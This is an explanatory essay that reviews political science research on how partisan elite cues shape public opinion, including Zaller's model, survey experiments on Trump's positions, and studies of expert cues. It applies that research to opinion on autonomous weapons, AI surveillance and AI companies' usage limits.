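# How partisan elite cues move public opinion on military and surveillance uses of AI

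## What is an elite cue, and why would people follow one?

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, a party, an official or another prominent figure about where they stand on an issue. Examples include a president's speech in favour of a new weapon, a senator's complaint about a technology company, and a news report that most Democrats in Congress oppose a bill. Cue-taking means forming or changing an opinion because of who holds it rather than because of the arguments for it. Political scientists have debated cue-taking for more than half a century, and the debate now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces already use in combat.

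Suppose that most Republicans and most Democrats agree that a machine should not decide by itself to kill a person. A president then announces that the armed forces need such machines, and leaders of the other party object. Voters may continue to agree, or they may divide by party within weeks. This matters to AI companies because some of them set company limits, which are rules forbidding certain uses of their models, whether in a public pledge, a usage policy or a contract. A company that turns down a government request is in a strong political position while voters of both parties would have turned it down too. Once the refusal has become one party's cause, the other party can win votes by attacking the company. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI developer Anthropic over such limits made the question pressing.

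An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing information on a whole population instead of on named suspects. Both definitions leave some cases unclear. A soldier who approves a computer's list of targets has formally decided on each attack, but Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *Beyond Killer Robots* that time pressure can make this kind of oversight more formal than meaningful. This gives leaders some freedom to present a weapon to voters as safely under control or as out of control.

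Party identification is a person's lasting sense of belonging to a party, which can persist even when they vote for the other side. An in-party cue comes from the party a person identifies with, and an out-party cue comes from the opposing party. The partisan gap is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, in percentage points. In a hypothetical poll where 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans oppose a weapon, the gap is 8 points. If Republican opposition then drops to 40%, the gap grows to 30 points, even if no Democrat has changed their answer.

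### Why unfamiliar subjects invite cues

Hardly anyone outside the armed forces has watched a targeting system at work, and a well-run surveillance programme is invisible to the people in it. Jungherr and colleagues, who surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, start from the premise that most people meet military AI only indirectly and will therefore fall back on shortcuts and on whatever beliefs come easily to mind. Their results fit the premise. The best predictor of support for military AI was a respondent's view of the benefits of AI in general, ahead of hawkishness in foreign policy. People seem to have carried a judgement over from the AI they knew to the AI they did not. (These are correlations, and a general liking for technology could lie behind both answers.)

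In 1922, the journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that people must hold opinions about far more of the world than they can observe. *Information, predispositions, and opinion* (1992), a chapter by the political scientist John Zaller, builds on Lippmann and argues that "every opinion is a marriage of information and predisposition". A predisposition is a leaning that a person brings to the issue, such as a value or a party loyalty. The information has to come from somebody else, and on a subject like AI weapons it often comes from a politician or a reporter quoting one.

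The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that learning about politics takes time and effort that most voters sensibly spend elsewhere. A voter who has found that one party usually shares her aims can use its label as a shortcut, adopting the party's position without studying the issue. Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, regard international issues as especially suited to this shortcut because they are far from most voters' everyday concerns. Military AI is such an issue, and it is also technical.

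### Zaller's model

Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) combines several older lines of research into the dominant account of how cues turn into opinions. It starts from the finding that people often give different answers when asked the same survey question twice. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) found that only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer six months later, when chance would have produced about 30%. One respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

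Zaller and Feldman attributed such reversals to most people having opposing "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side over the other, on most issues. Earlier researchers had supposed that many people have no real opinion and answer almost at random. To test their explanation, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study in which interviewers asked people what came to mind on three domestic policies. When interviewers asked this after people had answered the policy question, between 36% and 48% of respondents showed some ambivalence. When they asked people to stop and think before answering, about three-quarters did.

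The full model has three steps, which give it the name Receive-Accept-Sample:

1. **Receive.** The more attention a person pays to an issue, the more likely she is to come across messages about it and to understand them.
2. **Accept.** People resist messages that clash with their predispositions, but only when they know enough to notice the clash. Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, lecture notes for a course at MIT, reduces this to a rule of thumb: the informed accept messages that fit their loyalties and reject those that do not, while the uninformed generally accept whatever reaches them.
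3. **Sample.** Asked for an opinion, the person does not look up a stored answer. She averages over the considerations that happen to come to mind, and those she has thought about recently come to mind more easily.

The last step, in which people answer a question by sampling the considerations in their minds, is the strangest, but there is some evidence for it that doesn't involve parties. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among others who were first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, presumably because that question made them think about fairness. Zaller and Feldman could not observe the sampling itself, so they tested whether the considerations people mentioned matched their answers. The correlation averaged about 0.4 when people talked before answering and 0.7 when they talked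 afterwards. People who have just given an answer may be justifying it, and Zaller and Feldman did not treat these correlations as proof that the thoughts caused the answers.

For cue-taking, the useful part of the model is a simple product. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she accepts it once received:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given that she received it)

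When leaders of both parties say the same thing, sending a one-sided signal, partisans have no reason to resist the message, and most people who hear it accept it. Opinion therefore moves in the same direction in both parties, and it moves most among attentive people because they are more likely to hear the message. When the leaders take opposite sides, sending two-sided signals, attentive people in both parties hear both messages but accept only their own side's, so they end up far apart. Inattentive people hear less and filter less, and the messages that reach them from the two sides tend to cancel out. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Opinion*, a set of lecture notes, applies the same predictions to war, calling them the "mainstream pattern" and the "polarization pattern".

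In 1971 President Nixon announced on television that he was imposing wage and price controls, reversing his administration's policy. Commentators across the political spectrum approved, which made the announcement a test of the mainstream pattern. Zaller (1992) reports in *The mainstream and polarization effects* that support for controls rose from 37% to 82% among Republican activists almost overnight, and by about 10 points among the public as a whole. Democratic activists barely moved, since they had tended to favour controls already. The attentive did move most, as the model predicts. But party activists are also the most loyal people in a party, so the jump among Republicans could owe as much to loyalty to Nixon as to close attention to the news.

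The Vietnam War separates attention from loyalty better, because the signals changed during the war. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) extended the model to two opposing messages to explain opinion on the war. Between 1964 and 1966, the pro-war message was still louder, and an antiwar message was only beginning to emerge. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. If liberals had simply been reasoning from shared values to a shared conclusion, the two groups should have moved in the same direction at different speeds. Their movement in opposite directions suggests that each group was responding to the messages it had received. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012), which reassesses *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* twenty years on, treats this pattern as the book's clearest evidence for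 the model.

The same essay reports that in 2007, when a Republican president was running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. By 2011, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more likely to say so. The gap was widest among the best informed in both years. Zaller concedes that polls like these contain no direct evidence of the effects of communication, though it is hard to think of a principle that would make deficits matter only under the other party's president.

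### An invented example

A simple calculation gives a baseline for judging how much a leader's statement can sway someone with few considerations. A pollster asks Ruth, an invented Republican, whether the armed forces should be allowed to use autonomous weapons. She holds five considerations. Two favour the weapons: they could keep American soldiers out of danger, and rival countries are probably building them. Three count against them: machines make mistakes, nobody would be held responsible for a wrongful killing, and the idea frightens her. Suppose three of the five come to mind at random and Ruth answers with the majority. Three of the ten possible sets contain both favourable considerations, so her chance of answering "support" is 30%.

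A Republican president now endorses the weapons and gives three new reasons, all of which Ruth accepts. She has five considerations in favour and three against. If she answers from three of these drawn at random, 40 of the 56 possible sets have a favourable majority, so her chance of answering "support" is 71%. She still has all three of her old objections and might well voice them on another day.

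Dan, a Democrat, starts with the same five considerations as Ruth. If his own party's leaders join the president's endorsement, he accepts the three new reasons and ends up at 71%, like Ruth. If they oppose the president with three reasons of their own, Dan accepts those and rejects the president's.

| Who answers | For | Against | Chance of "support" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth or Dan, before any leader speaks | 2 | 3 | 30% |
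| Ruth or Dan, after both parties' leaders endorse the weapons | 5 | 3 | 71% |
| Ruth, after the leaders split | 5 | 3 | 71% |
| Dan, after the leaders split | 2 | 6 | 11% |
| An inattentive person who hears and accepts both sides | 5 | 6 | 42% |

In a country made up of people like Ruth and Dan, there would have been no partisan gap in support before the leaders spoke. After the leaders split, support would be 60 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

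The shift is this large because Ruth had so few considerations to begin with. If she had fifty in the same proportion, twenty for and thirty against, as someone might on a subject she has lived with for decades, the president's three reasons would raise her chance of answering "support" only from 35% to 40%. The example simplifies Zaller's model by treating old and new considerations alike. In the model, recent ones are more likely to come to mind, so the effect should be strongest just after the speech.

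It also takes the president's position as given. Zaller stresses in a 2012 essay that leaders often pick positions they expect their voters to like, so some apparent cue-taking is politicians correctly guessing their voters' views. He also came to think the book had understated the importance of opinions leaders cannot easily shape.

### Shortcut or group loyalty

Zaller's model doesn't explain why Ruth trusts a Republican president in the first place, and there are two competing accounts. Under the shortcut account, which goes back to Downs, a party's endorsement is reasonable evidence about a policy. Ruth wants an opinion that fits her values and knows roughly what Republicans stand for, so she infers that a weapon they support probably suits someone who wants a strong defence. Under the group-loyalty account, party identification is more like attachment to a team, and an endorsement is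 a call to back it. This account comes from *The American Voter* (1960), by Angus Campbell and three colleagues, which described party identification as a "perceptual screen" through which people tend to see whatever favours their side.

Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation*, add that people can act on either motive with little effort or a lot. Someone using a shortcut may copy the party's position, or may infer from the party label what the policy probably contains and judge that. Someone acting on loyalty may adopt the party's position without much thought, or may look for reasons why their side is right and flaws in the other side's case, which psychologists call partisan motivated reasoning. All four processes can produce the same survey answer.

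Researchers have tested these explanations against each other by looking at who follows cues most. If people use cues as a substitute for thinking, those least able or inclined to think should follow them most. Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2020), in *Understanding partisan cue receptivity*, found no support for this in a series of survey experiments, which randomly give respondents different information so that differences in their answers can be traced to it. They found mixed support for the opposite pattern, in which strong partisans with plenty of mental resources follow cues most, as one would expect if people use their reasoning to support their party.

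Policy information is a better test, since people should need a shortcut less once they know what a policy involves. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, concluded from two experiments that people who have information about a policy are influenced by it at least as much as by their party's leaders, though few people have much. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, varied information and effort separately in two large experiments. Giving people details of a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but making them think harder did not. These results fit a narrower version of the shortcut account, in which people rely on party cues because they lack information, not because they are unwilling to think hard.

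Little and Nunnari (2025) also tried to separate weighing evidence from loyalty, using the order in which people learn things. A person who only weighs evidence should reach the same conclusion whether she learns of an endorsement before or after the other facts, while a loyalist who learns of it first should read the other facts in its light. Their first study, which used real endorsements of ballot propositions, found no sign of such an order effect. Pure party loyalty also would not explain the experiments in *Updating amidst Disagreement*, where partisans who knew their own party's view still took account of the other side's position, at least when they could place themselves on a scale instead of choosing yes or no.

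A party label is reasonable evidence of how a politician voted, but it can mislead. In *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, Dancey and Sheagley (2013) compared Americans' beliefs about how their senators had voted on seven prominent bills with the actual votes. Politically interested citizens were the most likely to be right when a senator had voted with her party and the most likely to be wrong when she had broken with it, because they inferred the vote from the party label. A voter who assumes that a Republican president's AI programme must reflect familiar Republican principles could make the same mistake.

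The mix of motives probably also depends on how far an issue has already divided the parties. In nine survey experiments on international subjects, Guisinger and Saunders attributed the same expert view to Republican experts, Democratic experts or experts with no stated party. Where the parties' voters were not yet far apart and many people did not share the experts' view, any of the three could move opinion, even experts from the opposing party. On issues that had already polarised, people resisted the unaffiliated experts and the messages widened the division. This evidence suggests that an AI company or a retired general could persuade voters of both parties about autonomous weapons early on, but would find it much harder after the parties' leaders had split.

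By then, explaining exactly what a company refuses to do might not help much either. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, a summary of Tappin and McKay's work, notes that some people may use a policy's details to judge it, while others may search them for hints of where their own group stands.

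## How far do party leaders move opinion in experiments?

Polls alone cannot show how much leaders change voters' opinions. If Republican support for a policy rises after a Republican president endorses it, voters may have followed him, he may have anticipated their shift, or some event may have moved them both. To isolate the leader's effect, researchers run survey experiments in which they randomly split respondents into two groups. The control group reads a short description of a policy, and the treated group reads the same description plus a cue such as "the president supports this policy". Both groups then say whether they support the policy. Because the groups are random, any difference too large to be luck comes from the cue.

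### The arithmetic of a cue

The cue effect is a subtraction:

cue effect = support with the cue − support without it

Researchers calculate it separately for the leader's own party (the in-party effect) and for the opposing party (the out-party effect). Together the two effects give the change in the partisan gap:

change in the partisan gap = Democrats' cue effect − Republicans' cue effect

Suppose that 30% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats in a control group support a new weapon. The partisan gap, Democratic minus Republican support, is −4 points. Among people who read that a Republican president backs the weapon, support is 45% for Republicans and 18% for Democrats, a gap of −27 points. The in-party effect is +15 points and the out-party effect is −8, so the gap changes by −23 points. About a third of that change comes from Democrats moving away from the president's position, and the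 rest from Republicans moving toward it.

Effects of this size are hard to measure precisely. If a poll of 2,000 people, half Republicans and half Democrats, shows the cue to half of each party, each of the four groups has 500 people. The margin of error is then about ±6 points for the cue's effect on each party and about ±9 points for its effect on the gap between them. A single question in an ordinary poll can therefore detect a 15-point shift in the leader's own party, but could easily miss a 4-point shift in the other party. One remedy is to ask each person about many policies and randomly assign the condition for each one.

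### When the president takes the other party's side

A Republican who agrees with a Republican president may simply share his principles. To separate party loyalty from conviction, researchers need a leader who takes positions his party normally rejects. Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on many of the same issues, so researchers could truthfully attribute either position to him. In their 2019 article *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some respondents that Trump took the liberal position on a policy, told others that he took the conservative position, and told a control group nothing about him. A committed conservative should reject the liberal position even if Trump endorses it, whereas a party loyalist should follow him either way.

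Many Republicans followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty moves opinion more than ideological principle does, and that for many Americans, calling themselves conservative is a poor guide to the policies they want.

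*Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* reused the design with a different sample and twenty policies, including a minimum wage above $10, background checks on gun buyers, tariffs on Chinese goods and military action to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The analysis covers about 21,600 answers, or a little over a thousand people at twenty questions each.

The study scored a liberal answer as 1, a conservative answer as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Its effects are changes in the liberal lead, which is the percentage choosing the liberal side minus the percentage choosing the conservative side. If 40% of Republicans take the liberal side and 50% the conservative side, the lead is −10. If 12 of every 100 Republicans then switch from the conservative side to the liberal side, the figures become 52% and 38%, and the lead rises by 24 points to +14. A 24-point effect can therefore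 mean that only 12% of people changed sides.

| Change in the liberal lead, in points | Told that Trump took the liberal side | Told that Trump took the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +24 | −15 |
| Independents | +3 | −10 |
| Democrats | −2 | −1 |
| Change in the partisan gap (Democrats minus Republicans) | −26 | +14 |

The shift among Republicans is far too large to be chance, while the shift among Democrats is indistinguishable from zero. Republicans therefore account for almost all of the change in the gap between the parties. The gap narrowed when Trump took the liberal side, because Republicans moved toward that side, and widened when he took the conservative side. Republicans also moved further when he broke with the party's usual position, perhaps because fewer of them already agreed with the position he took.

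The effect of a liberal cue depended heavily on approval of Trump. By the study's estimates, the cue raised the liberal lead by about 29 points among people who strongly approved of him and lowered it by about 4 points among those who strongly disapproved. It also had a larger effect among stronger partisans and self-described conservatives, as in Barber and Pope's 2019 results. Better-informed people followed the liberal cue slightly more, whereas those earlier results had suggested they would follow it less. This is another reason to doubt that cue-taking is mainly something uninformed people do.

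The follow-up also tested whether people stop following a leader on issues they care about. In an earlier wave of the survey, respondents had rated how much they cared about fifteen issue areas on a five-point scale. When Trump took the liberal side, the liberal lead rose by about 16 points among those who cared least about an issue and by about 6 among those who cared most. When he took the conservative side, how much respondents cared made no clear difference.

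That average also hides a difference between the parties. The study's separate estimates imply that Republicans who cared least about an issue moved about 32 points towards Trump's liberal position, and those who cared most still moved about 24. Democrats who cared least moved about 16 points away from the liberal position once they read that Trump held it, while those who cared most hardly moved. These are rough figures calculated from rounded coefficients, but they suggest that caring about an issue reduced Democrats' shift away from Trump's position more than it reduced Republicans' shift towards it. If so, a president could keep most of his influence over his own supporters even on issues they care about. On issues most people care little about, he might also push the opposing party's supporters away from a position they would otherwise hold.

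The design cannot show whether Republicans moved out of loyalty or because they inferred that a version of the policy acceptable to Trump must have safeguards the question doesn't mention. Tappin and McKay's results make the inference explanation plausible for some people. A leader's name probably has close to its maximum influence in a one-line question, because respondents have so little else to go on.

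### The speaker or the speech

Leaders usually give reasons for their positions, and those reasons might persuade people no matter who gives them. *Is It the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) separated the effect of the leader from the effect of the words by playing recordings to 13,099 Americans, all recruited as Republicans or Democrats, in the weeks around the 2020 presidential election. The excerpts came from two televised addresses on immigration, one by Barack Obama in 2014 and one by Trump in 2019. Each address combined protection for some immigrants with tougher enforcement, so the researchers could take both a pro-immigrant and an anti-immigrant excerpt from each. Some participants heard the president himself, and others heard an actor read the same words and were told only that they came from a presidential speech. A control group heard nothing. Participants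 answered sixteen questions about immigrants and immigration policy, and the researchers averaged the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

Two other groups heard Obama or Trump "pardoning" a Thanksgiving turkey, a White House tradition unrelated to immigration. These recordings did not change people's answers, which suggests that the sound of a president's voice alone was not enough to shift opinion by reminding people which side they were on.

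The presidents' immigration speeches moved opinion in the direction of the speech in seven of eight combinations of speech and party, by 2% to 8% of the group's starting value on the index. For a group starting at 0.60, a 7% change would be about 0.04. The exception was Trump's pro-immigrant speech, which did not significantly move Democrats. In most cases, the actor's reading produced most of the effect. People in both parties gave some weight to arguments for the other side, and excerpts that challenged their own party's usual position moved them more.

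Hearing a speech in the president's own voice, rather than an actor's, had an extra effect in only two cases. Trump's voice accounted for 60% of a 6.9% change among Republicans who heard him speak in favour of immigrants, and Obama's accounted for 44% of a 7.6% change among Democrats who heard him speak against illegal immigration. The president's voice had no extra effect when people heard their own party's president take the party line, or when they heard the opposing party's president.

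Afrouzi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people update their beliefs by the rules of probability. For someone who has already heard the words, learning who said them changes her belief as follows:

change from learning the speaker = (1 − p) × (A − B)

Here p is the probability she had already given to that speaker, A is how likely she thinks the claim is to be true if this speaker made it, and B is how likely she thinks it is if someone else did. The first term measures surprise, and the second measures how much more she relies on this speaker than on others. Suppose a Republican relies on Trump enough that A − B is 10 points. If she hears a harsh speech on the border and is 80% sure it is Trump's, learning that it is moves her by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If she hears a warm speech about immigrants and thinks there is only a 20% chance it is his, learning that it is moves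 her by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. A Democrat who relies on Trump no more than on anyone else has A − B = 0, so learning that he gave either speech does not move her, however surprised she is.

Participants guessed wrong more often about who had written the actor's speeches when a speech went against a president's reputation, which supports this account. But the guesses also complicate the main finding that arguments matter more than speakers. A Republican who recognises a typical Trump speech read by an actor has received Trump's endorsement without anyone naming him. Part of the measured effect of the message in such speeches is therefore probably the effect of the presumed speaker. This may also explain why party-line cues added nothing in the recorded speeches but worked in the written experiments on Trump's positions, where the control group's text gave no clue to his view.

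A president's name should therefore matter most where voters cannot predict his position. The paper mentions this possibility for new issues, such as the early stages of a pandemic, and AI weapons seem to be another. Before their leaders made any statement, few voters in either party could have said with confidence where those leaders stood on letting a machine choose its targets.

When presidents repeated their party's position to their own supporters, the gap between the parties on the index widened by 11%. When they argued against that position, the gap narrowed by about 30%, with roughly half of this coming from the argument and half from the speaker. The experiment measured only an immediate response, but it showed supporters following a leader towards the other party, as they had with Trump's liberal cues. A smaller Italian test had a similar result. Eurac Research's *Same words, different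 voice* describes how 521 people read generally positive statements about migration. Only some were told that the speakers were Roberto Vannacci and Vittorio Feltri, two right-wing figures known for anti-immigration rhetoric. Right-leaning participants agreed slightly more when they could see the names.

### What an endorsement is worth in dollars

Survey respondents can agree with a leader without giving anything up. An experiment by the news organisation POLITICO and the polling firm Public First, published in November 2025, instead asked voters to weigh that agreement against their own money. The firm questioned 2,051 American adults online between 18 and 21 October (Newsmax, 2025). Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical bills, described only by measurable effects, such as a change in monthly taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and by whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats backed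 or opposed them. Seb Wride of Public First said the firm "cut out all the substance of the announcement" because, once a politician has announced a policy, pollsters can hardly separate support for the policy from support for the politician.

From many such choices, a pollster can calculate how large a tax rise cancels out an endorsement. For the typical Trump voter, Trump's endorsement offset about $65 a month in extra taxes, while an endorsement from Republican lawmakers without Trump offset only $27. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, a Democratic endorsement offset $61, and they would accept a bill Trump endorsed only if it cut their taxes by at least $33. They would also have given up more than 1,000 new jobs in their state, or 40 cents off the price of eggs, to avoid backing a bill he endorsed, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing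 to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025).

Trump's name on a bill is worth +$65 a month to his own voters and −$33 to Harris's, a difference of $98. About two-thirds of that difference comes from attraction among his voters and a third from aversion among hers. In the written experiments on Trump's positions, by contrast, Democrats on average did not move away from his positions. One possible reason is that respondents already have opinions on background checks or the minimum wage, whereas they can judge a bill with no content only by its price and sponsors.

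Newsmax misread the result as evidence that Republicans were willing to pay almost twice as much as Democrats. It seems to have compared the $65 that Trump voters would pay for their own leader's bill with the $33 that Harris voters would forgo to avoid the other side's. The comparable figure for Harris voters is $61. Loyalty was about equally strong on both sides, but Republicans were much more loyal to Trump than to the party's lawmakers. On these numbers, a Republican senator who broke with Trump over military AI would have less influence on Trump's voters than Trump would.

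No respondent paid anything, and people are usually freer with hypothetical money than with their own. The results also came out just after Democrats had won a round of elections on the cost of living. Raw Story's *Trump voters reach ‘breaking point’ as prices continue to soar* quotes POLITICO's reporter, Jessica Piper, who took the $65 as a sign that Trump supporters' loyalty has a limit and suggested that his agenda might already have pushed voters past it. Voters can see higher prices in their grocery bills, but the drawbacks of a surveillance programme or a faulty weapon are much harder to see, so they may do less to offset a leader's endorsement.

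### Letters from real politicians

The experiments described so far all took place inside surveys, where people may guess what the researchers expect or enjoy cheering for their side. For *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with sitting American state legislators, who sent official letters to their constituents. The content of each letter was randomly assigned. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue, either with a long argument for it or with hardly any justification. Many recipients opposed the positions in their letters. A seemingly unrelated telephone survey later asked the constituents for their views.

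Voters often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter offered little argument for it. They also did not think worse of a legislator who had taken a position they had opposed, whether or not the letter explained it. Voters who punished such disagreement would push legislators to stay close to existing opinion, leaving them less free to lead. These voters seemed instead to reason that the legislator had probably looked into the matter.

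Broockman and Butler's experiment with letters from state legislators shows that cue effects can occur outside the artificial setting of a questionnaire. But the letters differ from a presidential dispute because a state legislator is much less polarising than a president, and no opponent sent a letter at the same time arguing the other side. The results are therefore best evidence for what happens when a local politician speaks on a subject nobody else is discussing.

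### What the measured effects leave out

In a survey experiment, everyone in the treated group sees the cue. The chance of receiving the message, in Zaller's terms, is close to 1, so the experiment mainly measures whether people accept it. Outside the survey, many voters never hear what a president has said about a technical subject. If a cue shifts opinion by 15 points among those who see it, and only 40% of the party's voters see it, the effect on the whole party is 6 points. But a long public fight can reach nearly everyone repeatedly. An experiment that delivers a single sentence doesn't reproduce the effect of hearing a message many times, or of hearing it from friends and commentators. It also doesn't usually show whether the change lasts after the survey.

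Most of these experiments also presented one leader's view at a time, whereas in real disputes leaders of both parties soon take positions. The Democrats whose opinions did not change when they read Trump's view might have moved a good deal if they had also read what Democratic leaders thought.

The cues in these experiments can be artificial. Bills with no content isolate the effect of a name, but voters never encounter such bills. In the study with twenty policies, the researchers randomly assigned Trump a position on each, including tariffs on China, which he had campaigned for. Respondents who read that he opposed the tariffs may well have disbelieved it, which would make the cue look weaker than a real change of position. Other respondents may have answered out of loyalty without changing their minds, which researchers call expressive responding, and this raises the measured effect.

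The hardest problem arises when the control group already knows where the leader stands. Those people have adjusted their opinions before the survey begins, so reading the cue tells them nothing new. If a share k of them knows and has fully adjusted, the experiment picks up only what is left:

measured effect = (1 − k) × full effect

If a president's view moves his party by 20 points, an experiment will show a 20-point effect if no participants have already heard his view, 10 points if half have, and 2 points if nine in ten have. An experiment that tested a presidential cue on AI weapons before any public dispute could have measured nearly the whole effect. The same experiment could show almost no effect after months of headlines, because the president would already have persuaded the control group.

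## When do people refuse to follow their party's leaders?

Some voters' opinions do not change in an experiment because their leader has already persuaded them, but others hear the leader's position and keep their own view. Several conditions seem to make this resistance more common, though the evidence for some of them comes from a single study.

### A divided public and an uninformed one

Guisinger and Saunders ran nine experiments at the same time in the 2012 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. Each experiment credited the same opinion to Republican, Democratic or unaffiliated experts. About 1,700 Republicans and Democrats answered most of the questions. The sources were typically groups such as "many Republican economists", so the study tested the effect of adding a party label to expertise. It did not credit any opinion to a president.

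The control group's answers show where the public stood on each issue before any message. Non-agreement is the share of people who opposed the expert view or had no opinion. Polarisation is the difference between the parties in that share:

polarisation = | non-agreement among Democrats − non-agreement among Republicans |

Experts thought the United States should continue not to retaliate against China over accusations that it manipulated its currency. Some 87% of Democrats and 92% of Republicans did not share that view, a gap of 5 points between the parties. Experts supported cap and trade, a scheme to limit greenhouse gas emissions, but 41% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans did not, a gap of 41 points. The gap on a plan to shift naval forces towards China was between these two.

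The table shows the percentage of the control group that agreed with the experts, and how many percentage points higher or lower agreement was among people who read the expert opinion. Brackets mark changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Issue and party | Agreed without a message | Experts in general | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's currency, Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
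| China's currency, Republicans | 8% | +16 | +18 | +20 |
| Naval shift, Democrats | 38% | +7 | +9 | (−1) |
| Naval shift, Republicans | 56% | +9 | (−6) | (+5) |
| Cap and trade, Democrats | 58% | (+1) | (0) | −11 |
| Cap and trade, Republicans | 18% | (0) | (0) | +11 |

On the currency question, people in both parties accepted the opinion from every messenger, including the opposing party's experts. In the control group, 55% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted retaliation, compared with 29% and 47% of those who read the opinion of unaffiliated experts. So a view held by most people in both parties can be fairly easy to change. If a poll finds that most Republicans and most Democrats reject a new weapon, that could reflect a firm shared conviction, or people may have heard only one side.

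On cap and trade, unaffiliated experts had no effect. Republican experts won over some Republicans but drove away as many Democrats, who usually favour the policy. Guisinger and Saunders conclude that messages on divided issues only deepen the division, and that polarising an expert view is a good way to stop it from spreading. But by their own estimates, the parties moved towards each other, shrinking the gap in support from 40 points to 18. The second claim fits the results better, because total support barely changed, which is all that an opponent of the policy needs.

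The claim about divided issues also rests on only two of the nine issues, cap and trade and a possible airstrike on Iran's nuclear programme. On Iran, where the experts opposed a strike, the message from Republican experts reduced Republican disagreement by 14 points, but more than half of that shift was to "don't know". No other messenger had a clear effect.

There is also evidence that non-partisan experts can reach a divided public. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments run with health authorities during the COVID-19 pandemic. Endorsements by partisan figures often made people less willing to accept a vaccine, and Trump's endorsement split them by party. Expert guidance and non-partisan information often had positive effects and rarely split people, even though the pandemic had long been a partisan subject. Perhaps people defer more readily to a doctor about a vaccine than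 to an economist about emissions permits. If so, a retired general might persuade more people about whether a weapon works than about whether the country should use it.

Syria was the exception among the issues that did not divide the parties. Few people in either party supported intervention, so by Guisinger and Saunders's reasoning any messenger should have been able to change minds. In 2012, however, the only clear gain in support was 9 points among Democrats who read the opinion of unaffiliated experts. Guisinger and Saunders repeated the experiment between 30 August and 4 September 2013, after a chemical attack in Syria, when American airstrikes seemed imminent. This time no message had much effect. The messages did not fail because people had already been persuaded, since more than 80% of the control group still did not agree with the experts. Guisinger and Saunders suggest that people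 in both parties were weary of war after Iraq and Afghanistan. Their opposition to another intervention rested on a decade of experience, unlike their views on Chinese currency.

People can also resist cues on subjects that are new to them. Few voters have thought about solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to slow warming. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description to estimate the effect of each. Republicans' policy preferences hardly changed whatever the message or its source. Among Democrats, messages from their own side raised support for combining geoengineering with emissions cuts only from 62% to 65%. People seem to have judged geoengineering by what they already thought about climate policy.

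### Arguments against the leader's position

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether people stop listening to the other side once they know where their leader stands, and published the results as *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021, they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans, made up of Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. Each answered questions on 5 of 24 policy issues. Before each question, people read their leader's position, an argument against that position, both or neither. On whether the military should be allowed to waterboard terrorism suspects, for example, some Trump voters read that he approved of such techniques. Others read a paragraph citing a 2014 Senate report to argue that the techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence.

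An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose that support on a seven-point scale averages 4.0 among Republicans who read nothing, 4.5 among those who read only that Trump supports the policy, and 3.7 among those who read only the argument against it. The argument alone lowers support by 0.3. If knowing Trump's position made people ignore the argument, those who read both would average 4.5. If they gave each its usual weight, they would average 4.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.2. The test is therefore:

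blunting = (both − leader's position only) − (argument only − neither)

Blunting, the weakening of an argument's effect by an opposing cue from party leaders, is 0.3 when people ignore the argument and 0 when they give it full weight. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found no sign of blunting on any issue or in any group of voters they looked at. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Tappin and Rand write that they had expected the opposite. Thomas Brailey and Edmund Kelly independently checked the analysis and report in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (2024) that the results held up.

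This finding fits poorly with the "accept" step of Zaller's model, in which people resist messages that they can see conflict with their loyalties. Telling Trump voters that Trump disagreed with an argument made the conflict obvious but did not make the argument less persuasive. One possible reason is that the waterboarding text relied on a Senate report rather than the word of a Democratic leader.

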